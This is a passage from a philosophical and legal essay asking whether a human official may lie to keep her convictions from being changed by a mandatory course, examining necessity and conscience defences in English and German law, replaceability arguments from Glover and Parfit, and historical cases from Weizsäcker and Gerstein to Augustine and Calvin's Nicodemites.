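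Rawls argues that a breach of the law can appeal to the public's sense of justice only if the public can see it. Evasion is hidden, so evaders cannot claim the credit due to people who make such an appeal. But evasion can still be conscientious, and people who hid runaway slaves acted with very little self-regard. Their example is a useful corrective to Arendt because it shows that secrecy alone is little evidence of whom a person is protecting. The officer is still an odd sort of evader. The people who sheltered slaves hid what they were doing for someone else, whereas the officer in version B has only a state of mind to hide.

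### Injured consciences in English courts

A court could avoid most of these arguments by asking whether necessity or duress covers damage to a person's conscience. English judges have said that duress does not, because it requires a threat of death or serious physical injury.

The exclusion of psychological injury comes from *R v Baker and Wilkins* (1997). A father had kept a child after an access visit, and the mother and a co-defendant damaged his front door trying to get the child back. They said they feared for the child's mental state. The Court of Appeal refused to extend duress of circumstances to cover psychological injury. Their fear was for someone else, so the rule is clearly aimed at a type of harm rather than at selfish defendants. Judges presumably find this harm too easy to allege and too hard to check. The line is uncomfortable because in the same year the House of Lords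 held that a recognised psychiatric illness can count as bodily harm when a defendant *causes* it, in that instance by making silent telephone calls.

Abolishing the exclusion would not help the officer much. A wounded conscience usually means the distress of someone who acts against a conviction she still holds. *Public Sorrows and Private Pleasures*, a philosophical book, likens it to "the threat of dissolution of one's own deepest self". In version B, the ministry proposes to remove the officer's conviction rather than order her to violate it, and if the course succeeds, the distress will go too. A psychiatrist who examined her a month later might find her content, with no condition to treat. Her loss would not be one of mental health, so a law of necessity that recognised psychological harm would still not cover it. The Court of Appeal's remark that nobody may commit a crime for her own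 "peace of mind" does not address her situation either, since peace of mind is what the course offers.

English courts have been no more lenient with defendants who acted on conscience. In *Blake v DPP* (1993), a vicar who opposed the Gulf War wrote a biblical quotation on a pillar near the Houses of Parliament. He said he was carrying out God's instructions, but the judges held that this belief, however genuine, gave him no lawful excuse for damaging the pillar. Conscience matters more in sentencing. In a 2006 case about protesters at a military airbase, Lord Hoffmann described an understanding in which protesters act proportionately and show their sincerity by accepting the penalty, and the courts respond with restraint. The officer lied to avoid the consequences, and so could hardly ask for that restraint.

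American protesters have occasionally done better. Delmas describes forty-four people in Vermont who occupied a senator's office because he supported sending arms to the contras, the rebels in Nicaragua. In 1984 a jury acquitted them on a necessity defence. They claimed to be averting harm to Nicaraguans, and did not need to argue that obeying the law would have damaged their own consciences. Delmas doubts that they would have got as far a few years later, after a federal appeal court had required such defendants to show an imminent harm, a causal connection between the protest and preventing that harm, and the absence of any legal alternative.

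Brownlee wants the law to recognise both kinds of claim. She proposes a necessity defence based on basic human needs, which would be a justification, and a "demands-of-conviction" defence, which would be an excuse. The excuse would rest on respect for a person's autonomy and on the psychological burden of obeying a law that conflicts with her deepest commitments. It comes closer than anything in English law to treating a person's holding of a value as worth protecting for her own sake. But it favours people who break the law openly, so someone who successfully lied to an authority would be among the least likely to benefit.

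### The German conscience offender

German law offers a better starting point for treating a threat to one's values as a threat to oneself. Section 34 of the Criminal Code, which covers necessity as a justification, ends its list of protected interests with any other "legal interest", and Article 4 of the German constitution declares freedom of faith and conscience inviolable. A lawyer could therefore argue that conscience is an interest like liberty or property, and that a danger to it can ground necessity. Section 35, which covers necessity as an excuse, does not support this argument. It mentions liberty, but German lawyers generally take this to mean freedom of movement, which excludes freedom of conscience.

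Getting conscience onto the list is easier than showing that it substantially outweighs whatever the defendant damaged. A further difficulty is structural. In German law a justified act is not an unlawful attack, so the person it harms has no right of self-defence against it. If sincere conscience justified an act, everyone would have to tolerate whatever others sincerely felt bound to do to them. Arendt had much the same worry about Governor Barnett. Most German writers therefore refuse to treat conscience as a general justification for invading other people's rights, and the debate has mostly been about excuse and punishment.

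In 1922 Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who was then German minister of justice, drafted a criminal code that provided a separate and more honourable form of detention for offenders who had felt obliged to act by their moral, religious or political convictions. The draft never became law, and critics objected that political assassins have convictions too. Later writers distinguished the conviction offender, who merely thinks that he is right and the law is wrong, from the conscience offender, who feels that he has no choice. In a 1960 decision on conscientious objectors to military service, the Federal Constitutional Court defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person experiences as unconditionally binding, so that he could not act against it without serious distress.

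Legal writers still disagree about how far acts of conscience should be punished. Some would only reduce the sentence, arguing that the offender knew the law and chose to break it. Claus Roxin, an influential criminal-law theorist, argued in a 1988 essay that an act of conscience can exempt a person from punishment altogether, though the act remains unlawful and the exemption must not cover violations of others' basic rights. A few have argued that the constitution makes some acts of conscience lawful. Roxin's position fits best with the leading case, which the Constitutional Court decided in October 1971.

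The case concerned a married couple who belonged to a small Protestant association. After the birth of their fourth child, the wife lost a great deal of blood. A doctor advised them that she needed a transfusion in hospital, but she refused to go. Her husband told her that the decision was hers, but he reminded her of the Bible passage that tells the sick to call the elders of the church to pray over them. She stayed at home and was clear-headed until shortly before she died. The criminal courts convicted and fined the husband for failing to give assistance, because he had not tried to persuade her to accept treatment.

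The Constitutional Court overturned the conviction. It held that freedom of faith includes the right to live by one's faith as well as to hold it, and that judges must consider this when applying the criminal law. A man in the husband's position breaks the law because his faith demands the opposite and he feels bound to obey the higher command, not because he holds the law in contempt. The judges said that society may disapprove of his decision, but that it is no longer blameworthy enough to justify criminal punishment, the state's harshest sanction. The criminal law must give way where the conflict puts a person under such spiritual strain that punishing him as a criminal would be excessive and would violate his human dignity.

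This is the clearest recognition by a major court that a threat to someone's convictions is a threat to him, but it is limited. The judges treated the husband's inner conflict as a reason not to punish him. They never said that his peace with God outweighed his wife's life, which a lesser-evils test would have required. Their reasoning therefore looks like a legal excuse, even though they based it on the constitution and not on section 35. It also helped him that he had only failed to act, and that his wife had made her own choice and shared his faith. He had also hidden nothing, since the doctor knew what the couple believed while there was still time to save her.

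The officer's difficulty is that she has no comparable conflict. Her conviction concerns how to decide an evenly balanced appeal, and in version B no appeals reach her desk, so it does not conflict with her duty to answer honestly. It would if it also required her to go on holding it. Some values do include such a requirement. Many believers think they owe it to God to keep their faith, so that losing it would be a betrayal as well as a misfortune, and a husband may think something similar about loving his wife. A view about the burden of proof does not usually include this requirement.

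A German officer could ask an administrative court to stop the course before it began, which would be a better remedy than pleading necessity. Freedom of conscience also protects the mere holding of a belief, and the state may not indoctrinate people out of their convictions. The ministry would reply that it may teach its staff how to apply the law, and the court would have to decide whether the course was training or indoctrination. If it found indoctrination, she had a lawful way to avert the danger, and section 34 covers only dangers that a person cannot avert otherwise. If it found ordinary training, she would struggle to persuade a criminal court that a change of mind was an evil at all. Her plea is strongest where the courts are too slow, or too afraid of the ministry, to stop the course.

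## Whether keeping one's values protects other people

In version C the officer still decides appeals, so she can claim something that would be false in version B: applicants are safer while she keeps her convictions. Her full argument has five steps:

1. If the course changes her values, she will harm applicants or stop protecting them.
2. The harm will be serious.
3. Nobody else will prevent it.
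4. Lying at the interview will keep her values in place.
5. So she lies for the applicants' sake.

One advantage of this argument over an appeal to conscience is that its premises are mostly about what will happen to other people, so outsiders can check them and even put rough numbers on them.

### Twenty applicants or two

Suppose the officer wrongly refuses 10 of her 200 appeals each year, and a retrained officer would wrongly refuse 30. If she lies and keeps her convictions, she spares 20 people a year from wrongful refusal. Some of them would otherwise face prison or torture in the countries they fled, and a false answer at an interview matters little compared with that.

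But the lie spares 20 only if she would otherwise take the course, and she can resign instead. Suppose her likely successor, a careful man with no strong views about the benefit of the doubt, would wrongly refuse only 12. By resigning, she would spare 18 of the 20 without lying, so she needs the lie only to spare the other 2.

She may also be wrong about the standard. Counting these refusals as wrong assumes that an applicant should win when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is what she and the ministry disagree about. If the ministry is right, her leniency lets in some people who should have been kept out, perhaps including men who tortured other refugees, and other people will suffer as a result. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that her standard is wrong, and that keeping it would then wrong 20 people a year. Her expected gain over a retrained officer is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 =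 12 people a year, but it would be zero if her standard were as likely to be wrong as right.

| What she would do if she did not lie | Chance that her standard is mistaken | Expected number of people the lie spares each year |
|---|---|---|
| Take the course | None | 20 |
| Take the course | One in five | 12 |
| Take the course | Even | 0 |
| Resign | None | 2 |
| Resign | One in five | 1.2 |

The last row assumes that, if she is mistaken, she wrongs 2 more people a year than her successor would. All these calculations treat the wrongs on both sides as equally bad. If each person harmed by her leniency suffered four times as much as a wrongly refused applicant, her gain over a retrained officer would fall to zero once the chance that she is mistaken reached one in five.

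The course would remove the same conviction by the same methods whether 20 applicants depended on that conviction or none did, so the officer's interest in her own integrity is the same in every row. At even odds, she can't justify lying as a way to protect applicants, but she may still have good reason to dread the course. She would also keep her convictions if she resigned, so her reason for lying instead has to be the 2 applicants or her wish to keep her job.

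### If somebody else would do it anyway

The officer says that nobody else will protect the applicants. People often excuse themselves by saying the opposite, that someone else will do the job if they don't. A scientist might say this to justify developing chemical weapons, the kind of job Williams's George refused. Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). He pointed out that it would seem to excuse hired killers and torturers too, since somebody will always take those jobs. Yet anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, as Glover did, will find it hard to refute.

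He more easily rejected the weaker excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Saving one life is worth no less because thousands of others can't be saved. So the officer need not be embarrassed that she spares only 2 of all the people her ministry sets out to deport.

A harm also does not disappear when many people share in causing it. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each bandit has caused a hundredth of it.

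His main answer to the scientist is that taking the job has side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, but the rival who would otherwise get the job might not. If he refuses on principle, he makes weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Much of this also applies to the officer. If she resigned and said why, her colleagues would have a reason to question the new policy. If she lied, colleagues who secretly share her view would see one more person who seems to disagree with them.

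Glover thought it adds little to ask what would happen if every officer with her convictions resigned. He followed the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act has to include what other people are doing. The officer would be resigning *when a decent successor is available*, and if everyone resigned only under that condition, no great harm would follow. But one resignation can lead to others, just as a small party that loses votes can lose more because fewer people think it worth supporting. Glover calls this a spiral. The first officer to leave may have a successor who wrongly refuses 12 people, while the tenth may have one who wrongly refuses 30, because by then the ministry has run out of careful men with no strong views.

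Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may be right that his refusal would change nothing. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply that does not depend on side effects. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Something similar seems true of an official who signs a deportation order his deputy would otherwise have signed.

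Parfit's reply makes it harder to excuse a harm, but it does not support a claim to have prevented one. A lie is necessary to prevent a harm only if the harm would have happened without it. If the officer's successor would have allowed the same appeal, or a higher court would have corrected the mistake, the applicant did not need the officer's lie, even if she sincerely told it for his sake. If judges reversed half of the 20 extra refusals a retrained officer would make each year, the lie would spare 10 people a year, not 20.

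### What the lie costs to keep up

The officer also assumes that lying will preserve her values, and that while she keeps them they will go on protecting people. Glover gives some reason to doubt both. He imagines taking the weapons job to do it badly, working as slowly as he can without being fired. He thinks he might underestimate how this bad faith would affect him. Once he was used to lying in one part of his life, he might find it hard not to lie in the rest. He says consequences can justify some lies but seldom a policy of constant lying, if only because people are bad at keeping one part of the mind separate from another. He also worries about self-disgust, because people who lose their self-respect tend to stop behaving well.

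A single lie at an interview does not commit the officer to a policy of deception, but the ministry can also examine her decisions, and she will attract attention if she professes the new doctrine while allowing as many appeals as before. Suppose she wrongly refuses 8 extra people a year to make her figures look normal, bringing her total to 18. That is still 12 fewer than a retrained officer, but 6 more than her successor, an indifferent man acting from habit. The applicants would then be better off if she left, even though she has kept her convictions.

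If the ministry discovers the lie, it would have an excuse to reopen every appeal she ever allowed. Knowing this, she might become more cautious each year about using the convictions she lied to keep. Glover retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about an old woman in a lake of fire whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel holds out the onion to pull her out. Other sinners catch hold of her, and she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion. The onion breaks and she falls back. Glover uses the story to criticize people who value their own clean hands above other people's lives. An officer who lies to keep her convictions and is then too afraid to act on them makes much the same mistake.

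### Shayler and the bomb in the building

English judges have considered a broadly similar argument about protecting others. David Shayler worked for MI5, the British security service, from 1991 to 1996. In August 1997 he gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday*, which paid him a substantial sum, and he left the country the day before it published his story. He returned three years later to face charges under the Official Secrets Act. His lawyers wanted to tell the jury that he had acted from necessity because MI5 was so incompetent that members of the public would die unless somebody exposed it. Shayler had revealed secrets rather than told lies, but like the officer, he said he was protecting unknown people from what a state body would do to them if nobody stopped it.

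In 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted that necessity can be a defence to disclosing official secrets, but held that Shayler had no chance of establishing it.

One difficulty was deciding whom Shayler was responsible for. He said that a member of the security service owes a duty to the public at large. The judges based responsibility on the choice a defendant faces. In their example of the bomber, the man under threat has to decide whether to give way, and having that choice makes him responsible for the people in the building. He doesn't need to be able to name them, as long as he can describe them by the threatened act, as whoever will be in the building when the bomb explodes.

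This explained an awkward precedent, *Regina v Pommell* (1995), in which a man caught with a loaded gun said he had taken it the previous evening "off a geezer who was going to do some damage with it". The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered his defence. Nobody at that appeal seems to have asked what duty Pommell had to the people his friend might have shot. The judges in *Shayler* suggested that those people formed an identifiable group, and that Pommell was responsible for them because he was in a position to intervene.

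The judges also required a defendant to reasonably believe that he had to act now, because otherwise the harm would happen before he or anyone else could lawfully prevent it. The harm need not be immediate. The Court of Appeal repeated an earlier case's example that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have expected her to wait until the Gestapo knocked at her door.

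Shayler could not point to any particular incident that his disclosures would avert. Without one, the judges said, nobody could test whether the matter was urgent or whether his response was proportionate, and nobody could identify the people at risk except by hindsight. They contrasted him with a kidnapped spy who gives up secrets because his captors will otherwise murder his wife or child. The spy would almost certainly have a defence. An agent who claims that "someone, somewhere, might one day suffer" cannot possibly have one. Shayler also had lawful ways to complain, including to a parliamentary committee's staff and to a counsellor whom the government had appointed for worried members of the service. He said that he had been told not to approach the counsellor, but the judges replied that such a warning could hardly bind him once he had left. (When the case reached the House of Lords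 in 2002, Lord Bingham found it unnecessary to rule on necessity and declined to endorse everything the Court of Appeal had said about it.)

The officer can identify the people in danger more precisely than Shayler could, as the applicants whose evenly balanced appeals will reach her desk. Her claim of urgency is much weaker. People's convictions usually change slowly, and a retrained officer would make her bad decisions over months and years. In the meantime, the officer could resign or complain, and the applicants could appeal to a higher court.

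A stranger problem is that the officer herself, after the course, would be the one wrongly refusing applicants. The judges wanted Shayler to identify an action by "some external agency" that would put lives at risk. In the late 1990s the Court of Appeal ruled against two prisoners who said they had escaped because they would otherwise have killed themselves. It held that the danger has to come from outside the defendant. The officer could argue that the danger is external enough, because the ministry runs the course and foreign police do the torturing. But she would be asking a court to treat her own future decisions, made in good faith and under the law as the ministry explains it, as a threat that justified a crime.

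Some lies about one's convictions could pass the test. Suppose the officer is deciding an urgent appeal. Unless she allows it, the ministry will deport the applicant tonight to a country that has sentenced him to death. If she admits her views at this afternoon's interview, her manager will take the file away. She can name the man, the danger is hours away and no court is open, so a jury might well acquit her of lying. But the lie saves the man by letting her keep the file until the evening, not by protecting her values, since no course could have changed them by then.

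The same is true of a woman with a family hidden in her cellar who tells a policeman that she shares the regime's opinion of such people. She lies because an honest answer would lead to a search, and she is in no danger of losing her own opinion. Keeping a value could itself save someone only if the person would otherwise lose it as quickly as the danger arrived. An example would be a guard who is ordered to shoot prisoners at dawn, and whose superiors will drug him into obedience overnight if they learn that he means to refuse. Even then, keeping his values would save the prisoners only if no one else were available to shoot them.

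Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, came closer than Shayler to an urgent case. In 2003 she leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the invasion of Iraq. She could point to a particular war, weeks away, and describe the people in danger as those who would die in it. Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, notes that her lawyers raised necessity. The prosecutors dropped the case, so no court ruled on the defence.

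Scottish law is more generous to people who act to protect strangers. In 2001, Scottish judges held that requiring a prior relationship with the people in danger "has nothing to commend it", according to a handout on protest cases by Garden Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. It is enough that the person acting could reasonably foresee danger to them. The officer could easily foresee danger to her applicants, but she would still have to show that it was pressing.

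The Court of Appeal has rejected the defence of necessity even where deportation was hours away. On the evening of 28 March 2017, fifteen protesters cut through the fence at Stansted airport and locked themselves together around a plane that the Home Office had chartered to deport 60 people to West Africa. The court overturned their convictions in 2021, but not on the ground of necessity. Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty argue in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15* that the court was wrong to reject the defence. They point to an earlier ruling that people who plead duress may have several motives, provided that one of them is to avoid death or serious injury. That ruling would matter to the officer in version C, who wants to keep her values as well as to spare the applicants, because the first motive would not stop the second from counting.

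### Weizsäcker's "no objection"

People who served criminal governments have also used the officer's argument, saying afterwards that they had stayed to limit the crimes. Ernst von Weizsäcker was State Secretary at the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943, second only to the minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other senior officials in the Ministries case. He conceded that he had appeared to be a willing collaborator, or at least a consenting one, but said he had opposed Hitler all along, had sabotaged the policies he seemed to carry out and had helped men who were plotting a coup.

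The judges remarked in their *Judgment* (1949) that even the guiltiest men can use this defence, since they can always say that their "yes" meant "no". They would accept it only with full corroboration. Weizsäcker had weakened his case by not mentioning resistance when he testified at an earlier Nuremberg trial, though he explained that nobody had asked him about it. But the judges recognised that nobody could plot openly against a dictator, and they found a good deal of corroboration. Lord Halifax, the former British foreign secretary, testified in writing that his advisers had often described Weizsäcker as a convinced opponent of the Nazis who used his office to obstruct Ribbentrop. The diary of Ulrich von Hassell, whom the Nazis executed for his part in the resistance, also supported his account.

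Weizsäcker may have protected some people. In 1942 the police wanted to strip deported Dutch Jews of their nationality, so that Sweden, which looked after Dutch interests in Germany, could not ask about them. He sent the proposal to his lawyers and then questioned whether it was still needed, and the decree never appeared. The judges thought he was probably trying to hamper the deportations. When the SS wanted to seize Jews in Italian-occupied parts of Croatia, he insisted on waiting for word from the ambassador in Rome. In 1941 he advised releasing American Jews whom the army had arrested in France, because Washington might retaliate against Germans. In the same advice, he did not object to arresting Jews of European nationality.

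Weizsäcker's conviction over the deportations concerned a different exchange. In March 1942 Adolf Eichmann of the SS asked whether the Foreign Office objected to sending 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. Two days later the SS added 5,000 more. Weizsäcker and a colleague, Ernst Woermann, approved a reply that the Foreign Office had no objection. Weizsäcker told the tribunal that the Jews were already in camps, in a country where Hitler was having hostages shot, and that deportation might have looked less dangerous. He said only that this was probably his reason. He also said the Foreign Office could not have prevented the deportation.

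The judges were convinced that both men knew what usually became of Jews in the hands of the SS. They believed that Weizsäcker had stayed in office to keep opponents of Hitler in touch with one another and to be in a position to help negotiate peace, but they treated this as a reason for a lighter sentence and not as a defence. They held that one may not consent to murder in the hope of eventually getting rid of the chief murderer. They described the murder as a crime of "imminent actuality" and the benefit as "but a future hope".

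Weizsäcker asked the court to reconsider. Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants* (1949) record that it withdrew, by two votes to one, a separate conviction over the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and that it cut his sentence from seven years to five. It upheld his conviction over the deportations. One judge, Leon Powers, had argued that the Foreign Office could object only on grounds of foreign policy and that no such ground existed. The majority replied that the Foreign Office was also the only part of the government responsible for saying whether an action broke international law. They reasoned that Weizsäcker would have done his duty if he had said that this one did, even if the SS had gone ahead regardless. They called it "idle to speculate" whether anybody would have listened.

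So the tribunal refused to let Weizsäcker rely on replaceability, for much the same reason that Parfit would later give. Its refusal also exposed a tension in his defence, which required his signature to make no difference to the deportation but his presence to make a great difference to the resistance. Both claims could have been true, but people who want to keep a post tend to believe both too easily.

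Weizsäcker's case also shows that keeping one's values can do little to protect anybody. The judges accepted that he had never privately approved of the killing. He kept his values through five years as State Secretary, but they did not help the 6,000 people on Eichmann's list, because he answered as a man without those values would have.

An example from Williams suggests what a better defence would have needed. A traveller arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captured Indians. If he shoots one of them himself, the soldiers will let the others go. Williams did not think it obvious that he should accept, while Glover thought that refusing would be the wrong decision. Both assumed that the other nineteen would be freed if he accepted, whereas nobody had promised Weizsäcker that any lives would be spared in return for his initials.

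Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the German ministry of justice in 1941 and 1942, had a better claim to be irreplaceable. He told another Nuremberg court that he had stayed because a worse man would take over if he left. He was right, since the police killed far more freely under his successor. The prospect of a worse successor may be a good reason to keep a job, but it did not justify everything Schlegelberger did to keep his. When a court sent an elderly Jewish man to prison for hoarding eggs, Hitler wanted the man dead, and Schlegelberger handed him over to the Gestapo for execution. The judges convicted Schlegelberger. According to Famous Trials, a website on legal history, they found that he "loathed the evil that he did", but also that he had signed criminal orders and had lent the regime credibility by remaining in office.

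The officer can fairly say that her case is different from these. These judges convicted Weizsäcker for what he agreed to while deceiving Ribbentrop, and none of them blamed him for the deception itself. If she only has to lie to keep her post, their reasoning doesn't apply to her. It begins to apply when she refuses 8 extra people to make her figures look normal, because she then wrongs those applicants for the sake of others she hopes to help later.

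### Gerstein in the SS

Kurt Gerstein, a mining engineer and devout Protestant, deceived the SS for reasons that are hard to call selfish. The Gestapo had arrested him in 1936 for distributing religious pamphlets against the regime, and the Nazi party had expelled him. Early in 1941 a relative by marriage died at Hadamar, where doctors were murdering psychiatric patients. Gerstein joined the armed branch of the SS that March. By his own account, he wanted to see what it was doing from the inside and then tell people.

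The SS put him to work on disinfection, which involved prussic acid. In August 1942 he had to take a supply to the death camps in Poland. At Belzec he watched guards pack Jews into gas chambers and then keep them waiting for nearly three hours because the engine that produced the fumes would not start. On the night train back to Berlin he met a Swedish diplomat, Göran von Otter, and told him everything. He also tried to tell the Pope's representative in Berlin, whose staff sent him away. He told Protestant churchmen and a Dutch friend with contacts in the resistance. Von Otter reported the conversation to his superiors, but the Swedish government did not make it public during the war.

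Gerstein stayed in his post. He later said that he had destroyed some shipments of the poison and diverted others to ordinary disinfection. But invoices in his name cover about two tonnes of it, for Auschwitz and another camp, and nobody has established how much he kept from the gas chambers. He surrendered to French troops in 1945, wrote a detailed report on what he had seen, and died in a Paris prison that July, apparently by suicide.

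In 1950 a denazification panel in Tübingen accepted that he had resisted at great risk, but still classed him as an offender, which cost his widow a pension. The panel reasoned that after Belzec he must have realised that one man could not stop the killing or save even a small part of the victims, so he should have done everything he could to get out of supplying the poison. In 1965 Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the head of the state government, cleared him.

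Gerstein deceived for the sake of other people, not to keep his values. He had kept them through two arrests, and they would have been safer if he had worked in a mine instead of the SS. If the deception put his convictions at risk, he accepted that risk. On the question of motive, his case for deceiving is clearer than the officer's or Weizsäcker's.

The Tübingen panel treated Gerstein harshly. It judged his resistance largely by its results, and he could not have known in 1942 that the people he told would do so little. If he had given himself a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking action that would save a million people, the expected gain would have been 1,000 lives. An English court applying *Shayler* would probably dislike this calculation, because it multiplies a guess by an enormous number, and a man who wanted to keep his job could make the answer as large as he liked. But Gerstein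 knew the victims were real, because he had seen the trains arrive.

The panel had a stronger case about the poison. If Gerstein passed on consignments that killed people, he took part in killing them, even though another officer would have filled out the same invoices. Being replaceable as a supplier does not excuse those deliveries, but he was hard to replace as a witness, because hardly any other SS officer with his access would have described Belzec to a stranger on a train. That supports his decision to stay long enough to find out what was happening. An officer in version C who lied so she could copy and publish the ministry's secret instructions would have a similar justification, and a stronger one than an officer who lied so she could refuse 10 people a year instead of 12.

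## Religious and political believers who hid their convictions

Gerstein deceived the SS to help people who mostly did not share his faith. Members of persecuted religions have more often lied to protect a faith they shared with the people they hoped to help, which brings keeping one's values much closer to protecting others. Because a religion lasts only as long as somebody believes it, a woman who keeps hers by lying to an inquisitor may preserve it for her neighbours and their children, even if she never rescues anyone. Believers have often defended their lies in this way. Their critics replied that they were lying to save themselves, or that nobody can keep a faith by denying it.

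### Lying as medicine

In *The Stromata*, a work for educated Christians written around the year 200, Clement of Alexandria describes a mature believer he calls the Gnostic. The Gnostic says what he thinks, but may occasionally deceive "as a physician for the safety of the sick". Clement's example is St Paul, who taught that circumcision was worthless but circumcised his companion Timothy because he did not want to force reluctant Jewish listeners to break with the synagogue all at once.

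MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, reports that Clement and other Greek theologians allowed untruths that protect the Christian community from persecutors' enquiries. That would be a much broader permission than letting a doctor lie to a patient for the patient's own benefit, and Clement's chapter on the physician gives it little support. Clement does say that the Gnostic "gives himself for the Church", but he allows such accommodation only when the believer acts purely for his neighbours' benefit, and he excludes pretence that comes from the danger hanging over good people. On this wording, a Christian may not deny his faith to a magistrate in order to stay alive. Clement doesn't address whether a Christian may lie to the magistrate solely to protect other Christians.

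Clement favored fleeing from danger, and he seems to have left Alexandria during the persecution of about 202. In *The Stromata* he argues that a Christian who presents himself for arrest shares the guilt of the man who kills him. By this reasoning, fleeing also benefits the persecutor by keeping him from committing murder.

### Truth in the heart

About two centuries later, the same thought appeared in a defence of lying. The Priscillianists were followers of Priscillian, a Spanish bishop whom a Roman emperor had executed for sorcery in the 380s. Imperial laws now threatened to take their property, and they hid inside Catholic congregations, denying their beliefs on oath if necessary. Some Catholics decided to pose as Priscillianists to find them. Augustine condemned both deceptions in *To Consentius, Against Lying*.

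Augustine reports that the Priscillianists thought a person must hold the truth in his heart but owes it in speech only to his neighbours, meaning fellow believers. He objected that this would make fools of the martyrs, since by denying their faith they could have kept both their lives and their beliefs, and also stopped their persecutors from becoming murderers. He thought this conclusion so shocking that it refuted the premise. A reader who reveres martyrdom less may think he had made a good case for lying, since it seems to benefit both the martyrs and their persecutors.

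His answer was that belief in the heart is only part of faith, and saying so aloud is another part. The apostle Peter still believed in Jesus when he denied knowing him, and he would have had no reason to weep afterwards if inward belief were enough. A believer who lies to keep her faith has therefore already given some of it up. (Brownlee's view that sincere conviction requires openness is a secular relative of this.)

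Augustine also considered how lying affects other people. A Priscillianist who poses as a Catholic has to praise Catholic doctrine, so anyone who believes him remains a Catholic. A Catholic spy among the Priscillianists has to praise heresy, and may strengthen a waverer's belief in it before correcting him. By this reasoning, lying to protect oneself did less harm than lying to save other people's souls. The spies would also damage trust. A convert who learned how the Catholics had caught him could reasonably wonder whether they were still lying, and eventually all believers would suspect one another.

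These arguments rest on the consequences of lying, so one might answer them with a case where the consequences are good. Augustine therefore added an argument against all "compensative sins", small wrongs done to prevent larger ones. If we may sin to stop others from sinning worse, he said, then any enemy can make us do anything by threatening to do something worse himself. This is a serious objection to giving in to blackmail, but it has less force against lying to men who are searching a house, because they have proposed no bargain and will not learn that they could have extracted a lie.

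Augustine's treatment of the story of Abraham and Sarah shows what follows when the only question is whether someone's words were false. While travelling in a foreign country, Abraham said that his wife Sarah was his sister. Augustine held that this was no lie, because she was a close relative on his father's side and Abraham had merely not mentioned that she was his wife. But Abraham meant people to think she was unmarried. In Genesis he explains that he was afraid they would kill him to get her, and the local king promptly took her into his household. Augustine found no fault in the deception, although Abraham was protecting himself at Sarah's risk.

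The Hebrew midwives in Egypt did worse by Augustine's standard. Pharaoh had ordered them to kill newborn Hebrew boys. They let the boys live and told him that Hebrew women gave birth before a midwife could arrive. The Bible says that God rewarded them. Augustine said God rewarded their mercy and overlooked the lie. He thought better women would have openly refused to kill and, if Pharaoh executed them for it, would have gained eternal life. Eternal life would compensate the midwives, but it would not protect the next boys from whomever Pharaoh appointed to replace them.

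Augustine still thought that motive affects how bad a lie is. Stealing out of pity is a lesser sin than stealing out of greed, and someone who lies only to help others, without hurting anyone, comes close to righteousness. He admitted that he found it very hard to decide what to tell a dangerously ill man who asks whether his only son is alive when the son has just died, but he would not permit a lie even then. In terms of the legal pleas, acting for others gives a liar a better claim to forgiveness but never justifies the lie. Samuel Johnson, whom MacIntyre quotes, agreed about the sick man but allowed a lie to a murderer who asks which way his victim went, because we already have a duty not to betray the victim.

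### Protestants at Mass

By the 1540s the French crown had turned against Protestants, who could be forced to recant, imprisoned for life or burned at the stake. Many people who privately accepted Protestant doctrine kept attending Mass. They compared themselves with Nicodemus, who visits Jesus at night in the Gospel of John to avoid being seen. Their fiercest critic was John Calvin, the French reformer who led the church in Geneva. Cherdon (2007) notes that Calvin said these "Nicodemites" had chosen the name themselves.

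Calvin's *Traité des reliques suivi de l'Excuse à Messieurs les Nicodémites* (1921) reprints the pamphlet that he wrote against them in 1544. He regarded the Mass as idolatry, so for him they did more than keep quiet. They knelt before an idol and told themselves that only their bodies were kneeling. God made both body and soul, he replied, and does not share a person with the Devil. He sorted the offenders by what he thought they were protecting:

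- Preachers used a little Protestant doctrine to attract an audience and then a church income.
- Courtiers, fashionable ladies and church dignitaries enjoyed discussing the gospel, provided that it did not interfere with their pleasures.
- Scholars thought it enough to understand in their studies how the Church ought to be, and left the rest to God.
- Merchants and ordinary people were comfortable at home and resented the disturbance.

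According to Calvin, the Nicodemites themselves said that they dissembled to win over their neighbours and spread the faith day by day, and that this allowed the Church to survive and grow when it would otherwise perish. They argued that if every true believer left, whole countries would have none. Some of this was true. Marguerite of Navarre, the king's sister, had built a network of reforming preachers inside the Catholic Church and had won bishoprics for several of them.

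Calvin answered that God could look after his Church without their pretences, and that a man could sometimes teach more by leaving than by preaching. He did not insist that everyone emigrate, only that they serve God honestly wherever they were. He asked whether all their caution had ever established a church of ten people in a single village. He also asked them to consider honestly whether they were moved by concern for their neighbours or fear for themselves. He said that those who were judges should treat themselves as suspect in their own cause and leave the verdict to God. Coleridge later made the same objection to Dudley, in a case about killing.

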